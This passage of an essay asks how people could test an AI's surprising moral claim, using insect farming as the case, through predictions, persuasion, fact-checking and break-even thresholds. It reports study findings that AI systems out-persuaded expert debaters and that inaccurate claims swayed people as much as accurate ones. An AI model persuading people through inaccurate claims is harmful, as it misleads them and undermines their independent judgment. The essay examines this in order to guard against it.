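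But insects can't protest. The AI might predict instead that workers who kill insects all day will be more likely to quit, or that countries that ban insect farming will go on to treat chickens better. If these predictions came true, we would learn that the AI understands people, but workers might quit because the job disgusts them, and voters who dislike insect farming may already have cared more about chickens. An AI that greatly overestimated how much insects matter could make the same predictions. And if the predictions failed, insect farming could still be a grave wrong that has no effect on how people treat each other.

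### Whether people find the argument convincing

Perhaps the AI should just explain its reasoning and let people judge. We normally treat surprising moral claims this way, and it can work. McGrath says that if you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come to agree with you after reflection, I may have reason to think you are right where we still disagree. An AI could build a similar record with millions of people.

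The danger is that people may accept an AI's moral claim because the AI is persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive AI systems are in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, both before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

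Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people, some were the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. On average, the AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than the ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the tournament performers, and 4.6 more than the debaters.

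In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made its replies as short and slow as a human's. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In two further experiments, AI also beat professional canvassers, and its effect on real donations to Save the Children was more than three times theirs.

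The results on accuracy are worse for anyone hoping to use persuasion as a test of truth. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

These conversations were about policies, and most people may hold firmer views about basic moral questions. Still, we should run a simple control before treating agreement as evidence. Suppose the AI talks to 100 people who see nothing wrong with insect farming and persuades 48 of them that it is a grave wrong. The researchers could then have the same AI talk to 100 people who think insect farming is wrong and try to persuade them that it is harmless. If it changed 48 minds again, we would have learned only how persuasive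 the AI is, not whether insect farming is wrong.

We could make the test fairer by giving people short written arguments from both sides, having someone else check the facts, and asking for their opinions again a year later. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the first three experiments five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An opinion that lasted a year would be less likely to come from one impressive conversation, but it could still be false.

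People may also reject a true claim. McGrath points out that when a wrong is widely accepted, many otherwise good people take part in it, which looks like evidence that it isn't wrong. Someone whose kind and honest neighbour raises crickets may reasonably find it hard to believe that the neighbour is doing something terrible.

### How much of the claim we could check

The tests would be most useful for claims that people can check with evidence or logic, less useful for claims that depend on disputed theories, and least useful for basic moral premises.

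| How well we can check | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Measurable facts, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises | How many insects farms kill, and how long they take to die |
| Partly | Facts that we can detect only with a disputed theory | Whether crickets feel pain, and how intense it is |
| Partly | Whether a principle that people already accept covers a new case | Whether someone who objects to boiling lobsters alive should object to boiling silkworms |
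| Not independently | Basic moral premises | How much an insect's pain counts compared with an equally intense human pain |

Our confidence could still change in the case described in the last row. If several AIs with different training had long records of pointing out moral mistakes that we later recognised, and they all said that insects matter a lot morally, we would be foolish to ignore them. But we would be relying on our own moral judgment to decide that those earlier cases were mistakes, so this would never be as good a check as going outside to see whether it is raining.

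An AI can make its claim easier to check by not assuming a value for the disputed number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that insect farming causes 300 billion expected hours of insect suffering a year, and that its benefits are worth as much as preventing 30 million hours of human suffering. Farming then does more harm than good if an hour of insect suffering counts for more than one ten-thousandth of an hour of human suffering. Other researchers could check most of the inputs to that threshold, and people who disagree about how much insects matter could all use it.

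Some decisions can be made without the figure. If a cheap change to the equipment made the insects die in a second instead of an hour, it would be worth making whether an insect's suffering counts for a thousandth of ours or much less. A government could require the change without first deciding whether the AI was right that insect farming is a grave wrong.
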